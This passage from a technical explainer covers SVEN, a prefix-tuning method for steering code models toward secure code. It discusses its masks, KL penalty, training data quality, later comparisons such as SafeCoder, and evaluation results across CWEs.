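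This supports masking, but the program-level result may overstate the benefit of focusing the security losses on changed code. The KL penalty covers only tokens whose mask entry is 0, and a program-level mask has no zeros. As the losses are defined, that version of SVEN therefore also lost its KL penalty. A cleaner test would apply the security losses to every token and keep the penalty in some other form. The experiment also used only one model and one sampling temperature.

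The tokens `content =`, which open the changed line in both versions, illustrate the case for mixing mask levels. With line masks on both sides, the contrastive loss would raise these tokens' probability under the secure prefix, relative to the vulnerable one, when training on the secure program, and do the reverse when training on the vulnerable program. These opposing effects balance when both prefixes give the tokens the same probability, so training on them achieves nothing useful. Character masks on the secure side remove the first effect.

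In the mixed scheme, `content =` counts as vulnerable code and never as secure code, so the contrastive loss makes it slightly less likely under the secure prefix, even though the secure version contains the same tokens. The KL penalty on the secure program works against this drift. Line masks for vulnerable code therefore mislabel some tokens, but they ensure that there are vulnerable tokens to train on.

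### Fixes that change more than the vulnerability

A mask built by comparing two versions marks every change, whatever its purpose. Suppose the programmer who added `markupsafe.escape` had also renamed the variable `content` to `body`. The secure version's mask would include the new name, and training would make `body` more likely under the secure prefix and less likely under the vulnerable one.

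*Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) defines a tangled patch as one that combines changes with different purposes, such as a bug fix and an unrelated refactoring (a reorganization of the code that should not change its behaviour). Tangling is common in bug fixes. *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (2020) describes an earlier study in which 297 of 1,296 bug-fixing commits (recorded sets of changes) from eight projects were tangled, about 23%. Another study could classify only 549 of its 3,047 commits and estimated that at least 15% of the total were tangled. *FixMiner* (2018), which looks for recurring patterns in bug fixes, cites a range of 11% to 39%.

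A commit that fixes a vulnerability can consist mostly of unrelated changes. *Code Change Intention, Development Artifact and History Vulnerability* (2025) gives an example in which only two of the 164 lines in a commit address the vulnerability, while the others reorganize code and adjust features. A line mask drawn from the whole commit would be wrong on nearly 99% of the lines it selected. *CleanVul* (2024), which covers finding the relevant functions in such commits, warns that treating every change as part of the fix would label documentation, cleanup and new tests as security measures.

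The training method cannot itself correct for irrelevant changes in a fix. Masks keep unchanged code out of the security losses, but when a changed token is irrelevant, they worsen the problem by concentrating those losses on it. The masks' usefulness therefore depends on how well the fix pairs are selected. He and Vechev found that irrelevant changes were the main source of noise in the public collections of fixes they used, and they relied on filtering and manual inspection to remove them.

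An alternative is to choose the important tokens by their function. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains code models by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes programs and training makes rewarded outputs more likely. A second model, the teacher, reads each program and picks out the tokens that implement a security measure, each of which receives a fixed reward. If the teacher finds a vulnerability, it assigns a penalty, which the method divides equally among all the program's tokens. The method therefore localizes secure code but not vulnerable code, perhaps because, as with SVEN, a flaw that consists of a missing check can't be traced to particular tokens.

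On C and C++ tasks, this training produced code that was both correct and secure on the first attempt 38.5% of the time, compared with 26.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning with the same 7-billion-parameter base model. On Python tasks, the figures were 54.2% and 45.8%. These results support using local training signals for security, but the signals depend on the teacher's judgement, so the results do not test masks based on fixes.

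### Fixes in several places

If a fix changes two distant parts of a function, the mask can cover both, and each changed token has its own term in the losses. But the model always trains on a complete version of the function. For example, a fix might store a buffer's size in a new variable at the top of a C function and check it 50 lines later. When the model trains on the check, the variable is already in its context. In real use, the model may not have written the variable, and the secure prefix has not been trained to recover from a half-finished fix.

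The problem is worse when a fix edits several functions, because SVEN trains on one function at a time. *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (2020) counted the functions changed by each vulnerability fix in its data. Most fixes changed very few, but 20% changed more than 12. Some of that spread comes from tangling. When the spread is part of the real fix, a single function may show only a fragment of it, such as an extra argument passed to the function that contains the check. The versions before and after the fix would still be labeled "vulnerable" and "secure", and the mask would select the extra argument as the code that made the difference.

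### When unchanged code matters

The argument for treating unchanged code as neutral is that the two versions of a function are identical outside the edit. If one is vulnerable and the other is not, the edit must account for the difference, provided the labels are right and the function's security doesn't depend on changes elsewhere. Even so, the unchanged code may still affect security.

The position of the edit depends partly on the programmer's taste. The cross-site scripting fix could instead have left the assignment alone and changed the last line to `return markupsafe.escape(content)`. The function would be just as safe, but the mask would select tokens on the last line and treat the assignment as neutral.

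The same edit can also fix one program and be useless in another. *Favia* (2026), a system for identifying commits that fix known vulnerabilities, includes a case where a programmer wrapped a value in `stripcslashes`, a PHP function that processes backslashes in text. The change looks much like adding a sanitizer, but it did not resolve the reported vulnerability. SVEN can in principle learn to tell such cases apart, because the model reads the unchanged code when it predicts the changed tokens. To do so, it needs enough varied training examples, including some where a familiar sanitizer is the wrong fix. Pairs of vulnerable and fixed code supply few of those, since each secure version shows a fix that worked.

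Memory errors in C are a harder test because whether a line is safe can depend on code much earlier in the program. In one scenario for use after free (CWE-416), where a program uses memory it has already released, the prompt releases a buffer with `free(buffer)` and the vulnerable completion repeats that line more than ten lines later. With CodeGen-2.7B, this was the only main test scenario in which the secure prefix lowered the security rate, by 11.3 percentage points. The masks may not be the cause, because an early version of SVEN trained with the same kinds of masks controlled this scenario well.

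Unchanged code may also contain a vulnerability. Suppose the function in a fix pair is open to SQL injection and also writes a password to a log, and the programmer repairs only the query. The line that logs the password appears in both versions, so its mask entries are 0 and the security losses exclude it. The KL penalty still applies to that line and trains the secure prefix to preserve the original model's probability of writing it.

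## How does the KL penalty preserve behaviour elsewhere?

A prefix can change the model's predictions anywhere in a program, including in code unrelated to security. The KL penalty limits this on the tokens that a fix left unchanged. It compares the model's predictions with and without the prefix and grows as they diverge.

### Measuring how far a prediction has moved

The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the possible next tokens $v$, it is

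$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Unlike an ordinary distance, it usually changes if $P$ and $Q$ swap places. In SVEN, $P$ is the prediction with the prefix attached and $Q$ is the original model's prediction.

Suppose the original model is choosing among three names for a loop variable. The table shows how the prefix changes each name's probability and how much each name adds to the divergence.

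| Token | Original | With prefix | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| `i` | 0.7 | 0.6 | $0.6 \ln(0.6/0.7) = -0.092$ |
| `j` | 0.2 | 0.3 | $0.3 \ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.122$ |
| `k` | 0.1 | 0.1 | $0$ |

The total divergence is about 0.029. A shift a tenth as large, to 0.69 and 0.21, would give 0.0003, about a hundredth as much. The penalty therefore restrains large drifts but has little effect on small ones.

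SVEN adds up these divergences over the unchanged tokens of each training program:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{t=1}^{|\mathbf{x}|} (1-m_t)\; \mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x_{<t}, c) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big).$$

The factor $1-m_t$ is 1 where the token mask is 0, and the dot stands for all possible next tokens. In the cross-site scripting example, with SVEN's mixed masks, the penalty keeps predictions under the secure prefix close to the original model's on 15 of the secure version's 20 tokens, and predictions under the vulnerable prefix close to the original model's on 9 of the vulnerable version's 15 tokens.

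Both predictions in each comparison are made from the same preceding text. When the secure prefix is trained on the last line, `return content`, the original model also has the call to `markupsafe.escape` in its context. The penalty therefore preserves how the model would normally continue after a safe line.

The KL penalty is lowest when the prefix leaves the original model's prediction unchanged. If the original model gives `return` a probability of 0.6, the penalty is lowest when that probability stays at 0.6. The ordinary language-modelling loss would not preserve the prediction, because it keeps falling until the programmer's token has a probability of 1.

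### What the direction of the divergence penalizes

SVEN's version of the divergence weights each token's term by the token's probability with the prefix attached. The penalty is therefore high when the prefix raises the probability of a token that the original model would almost never generate. It is much lower when the prefix suppresses a token that the original model sometimes generates. The table shows both cases, assuming that the other tokens keep their relative proportions.

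| Change in one token's probability | Steered against original (SVEN) | Original against steered |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.367 | 0.100 |
| From 0.1 to 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.367 |

This direction makes sense for code because a single wrong token, such as an undefined variable, can break a program. A competent model usually gives such tokens very low probabilities. Losing one of several acceptable options is less likely to break the program.

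The drawback is that a prefix can remove an option with little penalty. If it cuts a token's probability from 0.1 to zero, SVEN's penalty is only 0.105, whereas the KL divergence in the opposite direction would be infinite. The difference matters mainly for large changes. For the loop variable, the opposite direction gives 0.027 instead of 0.029.

### Balancing the losses

With the weights $w_{\text{CT}}$ for the contrastive loss and $w_{\text{KL}}$ for the KL penalty, SVEN's full loss for a single token is

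$$\ell_t = \begin{cases} -\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - w_{\text{CT}} \log \dfrac{P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c)}{P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) + P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \neg c)} & \text{if } m_t = 1,\\[2ex] w_{\text{KL}}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x_{<t}, c) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big) & \text{if } m_t = 0. \end{cases}$$

Each token is subject to either the security losses or the KL penalty, never both. He and Vechev conclude that the penalty does not conflict with the security losses. That is true for any single token, but the losses still conflict because all three adjust the same prefix. A change that makes a sanitizer more likely in one program can also alter neutral code in another.

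In the earlier examples, the token `markupsafe` has a probability of 0.30 under the secure prefix and 0.10 under the vulnerable one, and with $w_{\text{CT}} = 4$ it adds about 2.4 to the loss. With $w_{\text{KL}} = 1.6$, the loop variable adds 0.047. About 50 neutral tokens with that much drift would add as much as the one security token, and a long C function has many more than 50.

To choose the weights, He and Vechev trained prefixes for CodeGen-2.7B at a range of settings, then measured the security rate and HumanEval pass@10, both at a temperature of 0.4.

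Raising the KL weight from 0.1 towards 1.6 made the model better at writing working code, whereas raising the contrastive weight above 4 made it worse. Control over security remained effective as the KL weight rose towards 1.6, but at every weight below 1.6 the model still wrote working code less well than the original model. Weights above 1.6 preserved functional correctness but constrained the prefixes so much that control over security suffered. He and Vechev chose 1.6 for this model.

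These experiments varied one weight at a time, so they don't show how the two weights interact. For example, a contrastive weight above 4 might do less damage with a stronger KL penalty.

The best KL weight also depends on the model. He and Vechev kept the contrastive weight at 4 throughout but used these KL weights:

| Model | KL weight |
|---|---|
| CodeGen, 350M | 1.6 |
| CodeGen, 2.7B | 1.6 |
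| CodeGen, 6.1B | 2.0 |
| InCoder, 6.7B | 3.2 |
| SantaCoder, 1.3B | 3.2 |

Model size alone doesn't explain the differences in KL weight, since SantaCoder has half as many parameters as the middle CodeGen model and twice the KL weight. InCoder and SantaCoder also learned to fill gaps in code, whereas CodeGen learned only to continue it, but no experiment shows that this is the reason. A developer using SVEN with a new model should therefore expect to tune the KL weight again, checking both security and functional correctness.

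### Why the penalty is an indirect guard

With these weights, the steered models came close to the originals on HumanEval. But He and Vechev acknowledge that the penalty is "only an indirect proxy" for functional correctness. Training never runs the code that the model generates, so the loss doesn't measure whether a change in probabilities breaks programs.

The KL penalty can be slightly higher for a harmless prefix than for a damaging one. For example, in a program of 100 tokens, one prefix might change only the model's choice of a variable name, lowering the probability of `i` from 0.7 to 0.25 and raising that of `index` from 0.3 to 0.75. This gives a divergence of 0.43 but does no harm if the rest of the program uses the same name. Another prefix might raise the chance of a fatal error at every token from 0.1% to 0.5%. Its divergence is only 0.004 per token, or 0.41 in total, but the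 share of programs without a fatal error falls from 90% to 61%.

The penalty also measures divergence only on the training programs, which people wrote. In use, the steered model builds on its own earlier tokens, which may lead to code unlike anything in the training set. By contrast, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes KL penalties commonly computed on text the model generates during training. The estimated divergence is the difference between the total log-probabilities that the trained model and a fixed reference model assign to that text. This estimate is noisier than SVEN's comparison of complete distributions, but it covers the text that the trained model writes.

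There is some evidence that divergence on the training task can predict the loss of other skills. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small neural network to tell odd digits from even ones and to classify pictures of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The KL divergence from the original network, measured on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how much the network's weights had changed accounted for 34% to 58%.

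In language models that learned maths, science questions or tool use, the KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting, as measured by tests of retained skills that included HumanEval. These figures are for the divergence of the original model from the trained one, the reverse of SVEN's order. In the small network, SVEN's order predicted forgetting almost as well, accounting for 93% of the variation.

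Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether reducing the divergence would reduce forgetting. Many sets of predictions solve the digit task perfectly, because any even digit is a correct answer for an even image. When they trained the network towards the perfect solution with the lowest divergence, it forgot less than with any other method they tried. This supports SVEN's aim of changing the model as little as possible, but the experiments involved neither prefixes nor code security. The researchers also measured divergence across the whole new task, whereas SVEN exempts the tokens that training is meant to change.

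Models can sometimes keep old skills without an explicit KL penalty. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning with and without the penalty, using language models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing it made little difference to the balance between learning and forgetting, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. After further tests, they concluded that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting mainly because the model learns from its own outputs. SVEN's prefixes are trained on code written by people, so they lack this protection. That may be why lowering the KL weight did clear damage in He and Vechev's experiment.

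He and Vechev suggest training for functional correctness directly, for example by rewarding the model when its code passes unit tests. This would distinguish the two imaginary prefixes above, but it would require tests for the training tasks and a way to run the generated code.

### A later test without prefixes

In 2024, He and colleagues compared SVEN's training objective with their new method, SafeCoder. They first trained two models to follow instructions: StarCoder-1B, an open code model, and Phi-2, a general-purpose model with 2.7 billion parameters. They then trained each on security examples with SVEN's objective, using eight KL weights from 0.2 to 25.6, each double the previous one.

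In both models, versions that wrote more secure code tended to write code that worked less often, and no weight gave the best result for both security and function. SafeCoder, trained on the same security examples, did well on both. With StarCoder-1B, for instance, it produced secure code 92.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% after ordinary instruction training, while pass@1 on HumanEval fell only from 20.4% to 19.4%. He and colleagues attribute the trade-off to conflicting objectives, since one part of SVEN's loss changes the model while another is meant to keep it the same. He and Vechev's experiment with the KL weight had pointed to the same conflict.

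This test evaluates SVEN's objective but not its prefixes, because He and colleagues trained all of the models' weights. A prefix has about a thousandth as many parameters and a more limited effect on attention, so its trade-off could be milder or more severe.

They also had to replace the contrastive loss, which compares a secure prefix with a vulnerable one, because they were training only one model. In its place they used an unlikelihood loss, which penalizes the model for giving a high probability to the changed tokens of a vulnerable program:

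$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{vul}} = -\sum_{t} m_t \log\big(1 - P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\big).$$

This loss is 0.92 when the model gives a vulnerable token a probability of 0.6, and 0.11 when the probability is 0.1. It depends on the token's actual probability, whereas the contrastive loss compares that probability with a second prediction. The balance between security and function could therefore differ from that of the original SVEN.

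The comparison also doesn't show whether a KL penalty is a poor safeguard in itself or whether SVEN applies it to too little code. SafeCoder trains the model on general tasks alongside secure code, while SVEN's penalty covers only the unchanged parts of the security examples. Applying the penalty to ordinary programs as well might preserve more of the model's abilities, but the experiment did not include that variant.

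## How much training data do the prefixes need?

He and Vechev trained SVEN's prefixes on 720 of their 803 fix pairs and used the other 83 for validation. They did not try smaller clean sets, so the minimum number needed is unknown. The evidence so far suggests that the pairs' accuracy and their coverage of the right weaknesses and languages matter more than their number.

### The 803 fix pairs

The pairs contain 1,606 functions, 760 in Python and 846 in C or C++, with an average length of 95 lines.

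| Weakness | Functions | Python | C/C++ | Average lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 408 | 408 | 0 | 18 |
| Out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) | 290 | 0 | 290 | 188 |
| OS command injection (CWE-78) | 212 | 204 | 8 | 29 |
| Null pointer dereference (CWE-476) | 156 | 0 | 156 | 174 |
| Use after free (CWE-416) | 128 | 0 | 128 | 112 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 114 | 66 | 48 | 59 |
| Out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) | 112 | 0 | 112 | 199 |
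| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 100 | 82 | 18 | 33 |
| Integer overflow (CWE-190) | 86 | 0 | 86 | 128 |

OS command injection lets an attacker's text become part of a command that the program runs on its own computer. A null pointer dereference is an attempt to use memory through an address that points nowhere, for example because a memory request failed. Integer overflow happens when a number grows too large for its storage space and becomes a wrong value.

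The dataset is unbalanced. A quarter of the functions concern SQL injection, nearly five times as many as concern integer overflow. Each weakness also appears mostly or entirely in one language, except path traversal, which has a substantial number of examples in both Python and C/C++.

Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev chose these nine weaknesses because all are on MITRE's top-25 list, a program can check for them automatically, and each had more than 40 usable fixes. Integer overflow barely qualified, with 43.

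### Faults in the source data

The pairs come from three public collections. Big-Vul and CrossVul start from CVE records, public entries for individual vulnerabilities in particular products. VUDENC covers Python and comes from a keyword search of commit messages on GitHub. He and Vechev inspected by hand the commits for the nine weaknesses they studied and removed three kinds of faulty example.

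Some commits were not security fixes. VUDENC lists one as a path traversal fix because its message contains words such as "path" and "fix", but the commit only changes a directory name in a list of licence folders.

Other commits mix a real fix with refactoring. One commit in both Big-Vul and CrossVul repairs a vulnerability in YARA, a tool for identifying malware, but also replaces `IS_WORD_CHAR` with the function `_yr_re_is_word_char`.

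The remaining fault was a genuine fix that works in only one project. For example, a commit to tcpdump, a program that records network traffic, prevents an out-of-bounds read by adding the upper of these two lines:

```c
ND_TCHECK_16BITS(&dp->icmp_cksum);
uint16_t icmp_sum = EXTRACT_16BITS(&dp->icmp_cksum);
```

Only tcpdump uses `ND_TCHECK_16BITS`. If a secure prefix learned to favor it, the model would call an undefined function in other programs. The label on this pair is correct, so checking label accuracy alone would not remove the pair.

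### More data of lower quality

To test the value of curation, He and Vechev also trained prefixes for CodeGen-2.7B on every function pair that the source commits changed. This set had 15,207 pairs, about 19 times as many as the curated set, and training took about 19 times as long. The resulting prefixes controlled security less well, and the model also became worse at writing working code.

The larger set included all 803 curated pairs, so adding the other 14,404 did more harm than good. Bad pairs are the likely cause, but the experiment also changed the amount of training. He and Vechev kept the same training settings, including loss weights they had chosen using the curated data. Other settings might have suited the larger set better. Training on 803 pairs drawn at random from the uncurated set would have isolated the effect of quality. The experiment also didn't test whether 15,207 clean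 pairs would work better than 803.

### Independent checks of the labels

While building their own dataset, PrimeVul, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024, *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*) checked the labels of 50 functions marked vulnerable in SVEN's dataset by studying the code, commit messages and vulnerability reports. They judged 94% of the labels correct. They cite an earlier check that found only 25% of labels correct in Big-Vul and 47.8% in CrossVul.

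Manual labelling alone doesn't explain SVEN's high score. The CodeXGLUE dataset also used human annotators but scored 24%, partly because it treated every function changed by a security commit as vulnerable.

The 94% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 50 functions, 47 of which were labelled correctly. A sample that small is compatible with a true accuracy from about 84% to 98%. Ding and colleagues had three annotators vote on the labels they checked in other datasets, but not on SVEN's. They also checked only functions labelled vulnerable, so the result does not show whether the fixed versions are secure or whether the fixes include unrelated edits, which SVEN's masks would select.

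Other audits also found poor labels in the source collections, though their estimates vary. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) reports on 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three datasets. Between 39% and 65% were actually vulnerable, depending on the dataset, and Big-Vul had the lowest share. The causes included commits wrongly identified as fixes and unrelated changes within real fixes, which are similar to the faults that He and Vechev removed.

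Running the code provides stronger evidence than reading it. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) used AI agents to rebuild old versions of software and try to trigger the vulnerability reported in each of the 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in Big-Vul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul. The agents confirmed 57.2% of the labels, corrected 19.0%, and left 22.3% undecided after trying to trigger the flaw. SVEN's dataset has not been tested this way.

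### Coverage and quantity

Clean pairs can still leave gaps in coverage. For SafeCoder, He and colleagues added 465 samples to SVEN's 803. The combined set of 1,268 covers 25 CWEs and six programming languages.

They found the new samples automatically, using CodeQL to verify fixes as He and Vechev had suggested. They kept about 150,000 of more than 145 million GitHub commits, choosing those with small changes and relevant keywords in their messages. CodeQL could analyze about 25,000 of these. It found a vulnerability before the commit and none afterwards in 1,211 samples, which they reduced to 465 by rebalancing and cleaning. One drawback is that they also used CodeQL to evaluate the trained models' code, so the models may have learned to pass CodeQL's checks as well as to write secure code.

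The SafeCoder paper trained two models with its method, using only SVEN's 803 pairs as security data. StarCoder-1B produced secure code 74.1% of the time, compared with 92.1% when trained on the paper's wider set, and Phi-2 did so 69.2% of the time, compared with 90.9%. The narrower data left Phi-2 no more secure overall than ordinary instruction training, which gave 69.9%. Both models wrote working code about equally often with either set.

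The results for individual scenarios show where the narrower data fell short. This table gives the average percentage of secure code from StarCoder-1B in three groups of scenarios. (Averaged over all 60 scenarios, the individual results come out about a point below the overall figures above.)

| Scenarios | No security data | SVEN's pairs | Wider data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness and language both in SVEN's set (18) | 72 | 89 | 96 |
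| Weakness in SVEN's set, new language (12) | 33 | 63 | 92 |
| New weakness (30) | 67 | 68 | 87 |

SVEN's pairs helped even when a familiar weakness appeared in an unfamiliar language, but they did almost nothing for new weaknesses. The wider data helped in both cases, which suggests that the overall gain came mainly from coverage.

The top row is a weaker test of quantity because only 85 of the 465 new samples match SVEN's set in both weakness and language. Most of its gain comes from one scenario, converting decimal numbers to text in C, where the share of secure code rose from 5% to 100%. Wider data also made some scenarios worse. For SQL injection in Go, the share of secure code fell from 100% to 5%, even though the new samples included eight Go examples of that weakness.

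These results come from training all of a model's weights, so they may not carry over exactly to prefixes. SVEN's prefixes did improve security for some weaknesses outside their training set.

He and colleagues also tested a way to correct imbalance. They treated each combination of weakness and language as a class and duplicated samples in small classes until each had a minimum number. For StarCoder-1B, raising the minimum to 20 increased average security and made results more consistent across five training runs, but higher minimums added little. Since every weakness in SVEN's set has at least 43 pairs, the excess of SQL injection pairs may do little harm. Rare combinations, such as command injection in C with only four pairs, are more likely to be a problem.

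### A learning curve for one weakness

A learning curve, which shows how results change as the training set grows, would be more direct evidence of how much data is needed. Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2024) measured one for CWE-119, a broad family of memory errors, in *An Exploratory Study on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Secure Code Generation*. They trained CodeGen2-7B and CodeLlama-7B on between 100 and 507 vulnerability-fixing commits, using LoRA and IA3, a method that trains only factors that scale some of the model's internal values.

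Security did not consistently improve with more training data. When the training set grew from 100 commits to all 507, the share of valid programs that were secure rose in five of eight settings and fell in three. With LoRA, CodeGen2's share rose from 62.5% to 79.2% in C but fell from 81.2% to 62.5% in C++.

Much of this variation is probably noise. In one setting the share jumped from 66.1% to 83.6% when the training set grew from 500 commits to 507, and seven more commits are unlikely to have caused that jump. Each result is based on only 90 generated programs, some of them invalid. The experiment also used neither prefixes nor masks, so it can't show at what point more data would bring SVEN little further gain.

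### Comparing training budgets

Published training sets for secure code differ greatly in size, partly because their examples contain different things. *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares seven methods, including SVEN, and uses the largest set in the table below. *SecPI* (Wang, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) uses one of the smallest to train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

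| Training set | Size | Contents | Part trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 803 | Fix pairs, 9 CWEs | Prefixes |
| SafeCoder | 1,268 | Fix pairs with instructions, 25 CWEs | All weights, or LoRA for larger models |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,327 | Coding tasks with security reasoning, 78 CWEs | All weights |
| Li and colleagues | 4,900 | Vulnerability-fixing commits in C/C++ | LoRA or IA3 |
| Lee and colleagues | 140,668 | Secure Python snippets | Small added parts, including prefixes |

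Lee and colleagues collected about 175 times as many snippets as SVEN's set has pairs, but the comparison is misleading. About four-fifths of their snippets were ordinary GitHub code that passed three static analyzers unchanged, and many may involve no security decision. As Li and colleagues point out, a C file containing only print statements has no vulnerabilities, but a model can't learn from it how to avoid them. A set of secure snippets also lacks the vulnerable versions that SVEN's masks and contrastive loss require.

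The masked security losses use only the tokens that a fix changed, so a fix pair provides less security training than its length suggests. Programs in SafeCoder's new samples average 367 tokens, of which fixes changed about 33 (9%). The 465 pairs, with two programs each, therefore supply only about 31,000 tokens for these losses.

### Why a small set might be enough

He and Vechev give three reasons why SVEN needs so little data. In support, they cite earlier studies in which trained prompts worked well on small datasets, but they do not test any of the reasons separately.

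SVEN can use a small training set partly because it does not teach the model a new task. The model already writes code, and training only changes which code it favours, whereas a vulnerability detector has to learn a different task. Consistent with this, Ding and colleagues consider SVEN's set too small and too narrow for training detectors. A proper test would train the same model for both tasks on sets of increasing size.

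He and Vechev also credit the small size of the prefixes, because training that adjusts few numbers can do less damage to the model. This explanation fits their finding that fine-tuning all of CodeGen's weights on the same programs damaged the model. But SafeCoder's success shows that a small trained part isn't essential, at least when training also includes many general examples (SafeCoder used 18,000 or 33,000).

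The remaining reason is that SVEN can draw on what the model already knows about code. Wang and colleagues provide indirect support. They had a separate model solve 1,327 ordinary coding tasks while reasoning about possible weaknesses, then trained other models on its reasoning and code. On CWEval, a benchmark that tests both function and security, this training raised the share of correct and secure programs written by QwQ 32B, an open reasoning model, from 48.2% to 62.2%.

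Training QwQ only on injection-related tasks also raised its share of correct and secure programs on memory-safety tasks by about nine percentage points. The training examples did not target memory errors, so the model probably applied a general habit of checking for weaknesses to knowledge it already had. CodeGen-2.7B is far smaller and doesn't reason before it writes, so a prefix may need examples of each weakness to have the same effect.

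## How well did the prefixes work in the original tests?

He and Vechev tested SVEN mainly on three CodeGen models, with 350 million, 2.7 billion and 6.1 billion parameters. On the 2.7-billion-parameter model, the secure prefix raised the security rate from 59.1% to 92.3% but made the model slightly worse at writing working code. All three models are small and weak by current standards. The largest solved 18.6% of HumanEval's problems with one attempt each, below the 28.8% that Codex reached in 2021. These 2023 results may therefore not carry over to current models.

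### The test design

The test scenarios came from the Copilot study by Pearce and colleagues. Copilot can fill a gap in the middle of a file, so He and Vechev rewrote the prompts as unfinished functions that a model could continue from left to right. They left out five of the study's 18 weaknesses, mainly because a person would have had to judge the generated programs. Nine of the remaining 13 also appear in SVEN's training set. The main test covered these nine, with two scenarios each.

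The original tests calculated the security rate for each of the 18 scenarios from 25 completions at a temperature of 0.4, and repeated this with ten random seeds. The overall security rate is the average of the 18 scenario rates, so every scenario counts equally, regardless of how many distinct programs the model wrote for it.

One strength of this design is that the training and test data come from different sources. The prefixes were trained on GitHub commits, while other researchers had written the test prompts by hand, so a prefix could not score well just by memorizing its training functions. The ten seeds varied only the sampling, so they don't measure how much the result would change with a different set of 18 scenarios.

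The choice of scenarios affects the average. One of the original null pointer scenarios has code that reserves memory, followed immediately by an instruction to fill it in. Every model wrote insecure code for this scenario, with or without a prefix. A scenario stuck at 0% can lower an average over 18 scenarios by up to 5.6 percentage points. When He and Vechev tested an early version of SVEN, they included the null pointer scenario, but they later dropped it as unsuitable. They had used its replacement to develop the early version, so the replacement was not an entirely fresh test.

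### Results for the nine trained weaknesses

The table gives results for eight of the 18 scenarios with CodeGen-2.7B. Each entry is the number of secure programs out of all distinct, valid programs, averaged over the ten runs.

| Weakness and task | Original model | With secure prefix |
|---|---|---|
| OS command injection: look up a user's details | 1.8 of 22.1 (8%) | 19.0 of 20.3 (94%) |
| OS command injection: list a folder | 4.1 of 18.6 (22%) | 21.8 of 21.8 (100%) |
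| Cross-site scripting: greet a user by name | 4.9 of 17.8 (28%) | 13.7 of 13.7 (100%) |
| SQL injection: unsubscribe an email address | 16.5 of 25.0 (66%) | 24.9 of 24.9 (100%) |
| Null pointer: read input into a new buffer | 6.5 of 22.2 (29%) | 22.4 of 24.1 (93%) |
| Out-of-bounds write: convert numbers to text | 8.3 of 24.5 (34%) | 18.7 of 23.8 (79%) |
| Null pointer: create a new record | 0 of 22.9 (0%) | 11.0 of 23.1 (48%) |
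| Use after free | 13.9 of 15.2 (91%) | 11.8 of 14.7 (80%) |

On the user lookup task, the original model usually pasted the visitor's text into a command, and the prefix almost eliminated this. The prefix helped less on the record task. The original model's code never checked whether its memory request had succeeded, and with the prefix it did so about half the time.

Only one of the 18 tasks got worse with the prefix. On that task, use-after-free, the average number of vulnerable programs per run rose from 1.3 to 2.9.

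In the scenario that reads input into a new buffer, the original model often wrote code like this:

```c
char* buf = malloc(1024);
fgets(buf, 1024, stdin);
```

If `malloc` fails, `buf` is a null pointer, but the program uses it anyway. With the secure prefix, the model usually added a check:

```c
char* buf = malloc(1024);
if (buf == NULL) {
    perror("malloc");
    exit(EXIT_FAILURE);
}
```

In the same program it went on to check whether `fgets` had succeeded, which the CodeQL query for this scenario did not require.

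The prefix worked better in Python than in C. Across the eight Python scenarios, the average security rate rose from 49% to 98%, cutting the share of insecure code by about 95%. Across the ten C scenarios, it rose from 67% to 88%, a cut of a little over 60%. More than half of the overall gain came from four Python scenarios, two on OS command injection and two on cross-site scripting. In all four, the safe version depends on a local choice, such as calling an escaping function or passing arguments as a list. In four other scenarios, the original model's security rate was already above 96%, so the prefix had little to improve.

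Discarding invalid programs does not explain the improvement. Out of 450 completions per run, an average of 20.0 failed to compile or parse with the original model, compared with 16.6 with the secure prefix.

The other two CodeGen models gave similar results. Without a prefix, all three had security rates of roughly 60%, and the secure prefix raised each rate above 85%.

### The effect of temperature

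He and Vechev repeated the main test at temperatures of 0.1 and 0.8. The secure prefix worked better at lower temperatures, whereas the original models' average security hardly changed.

The way temperature works explains the difference. At temperature $T$, the software raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$P_T(v) = \frac{P(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_{u} P(u)^{1/T}}.$$

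Suppose a program's security depends on one choice between two tokens. The table shows how often the model picks the secure token at each temperature, for two different starting probabilities.

| Probability of secure token | $T = 0.8$ | $T = 0.4$ | $T = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 62% | 73% | 98% |
| 0.4 | 38% | 27% | 2% |

Lowering the temperature makes the model choose the more likely token even more often. If that is the secure token in one scenario and the insecure token in another, the two effects cancel out and the average stays at 50%. With the secure prefix, the secure token is more likely than the insecure one in nearly every scenario, so lowering the temperature helps in almost all of them.

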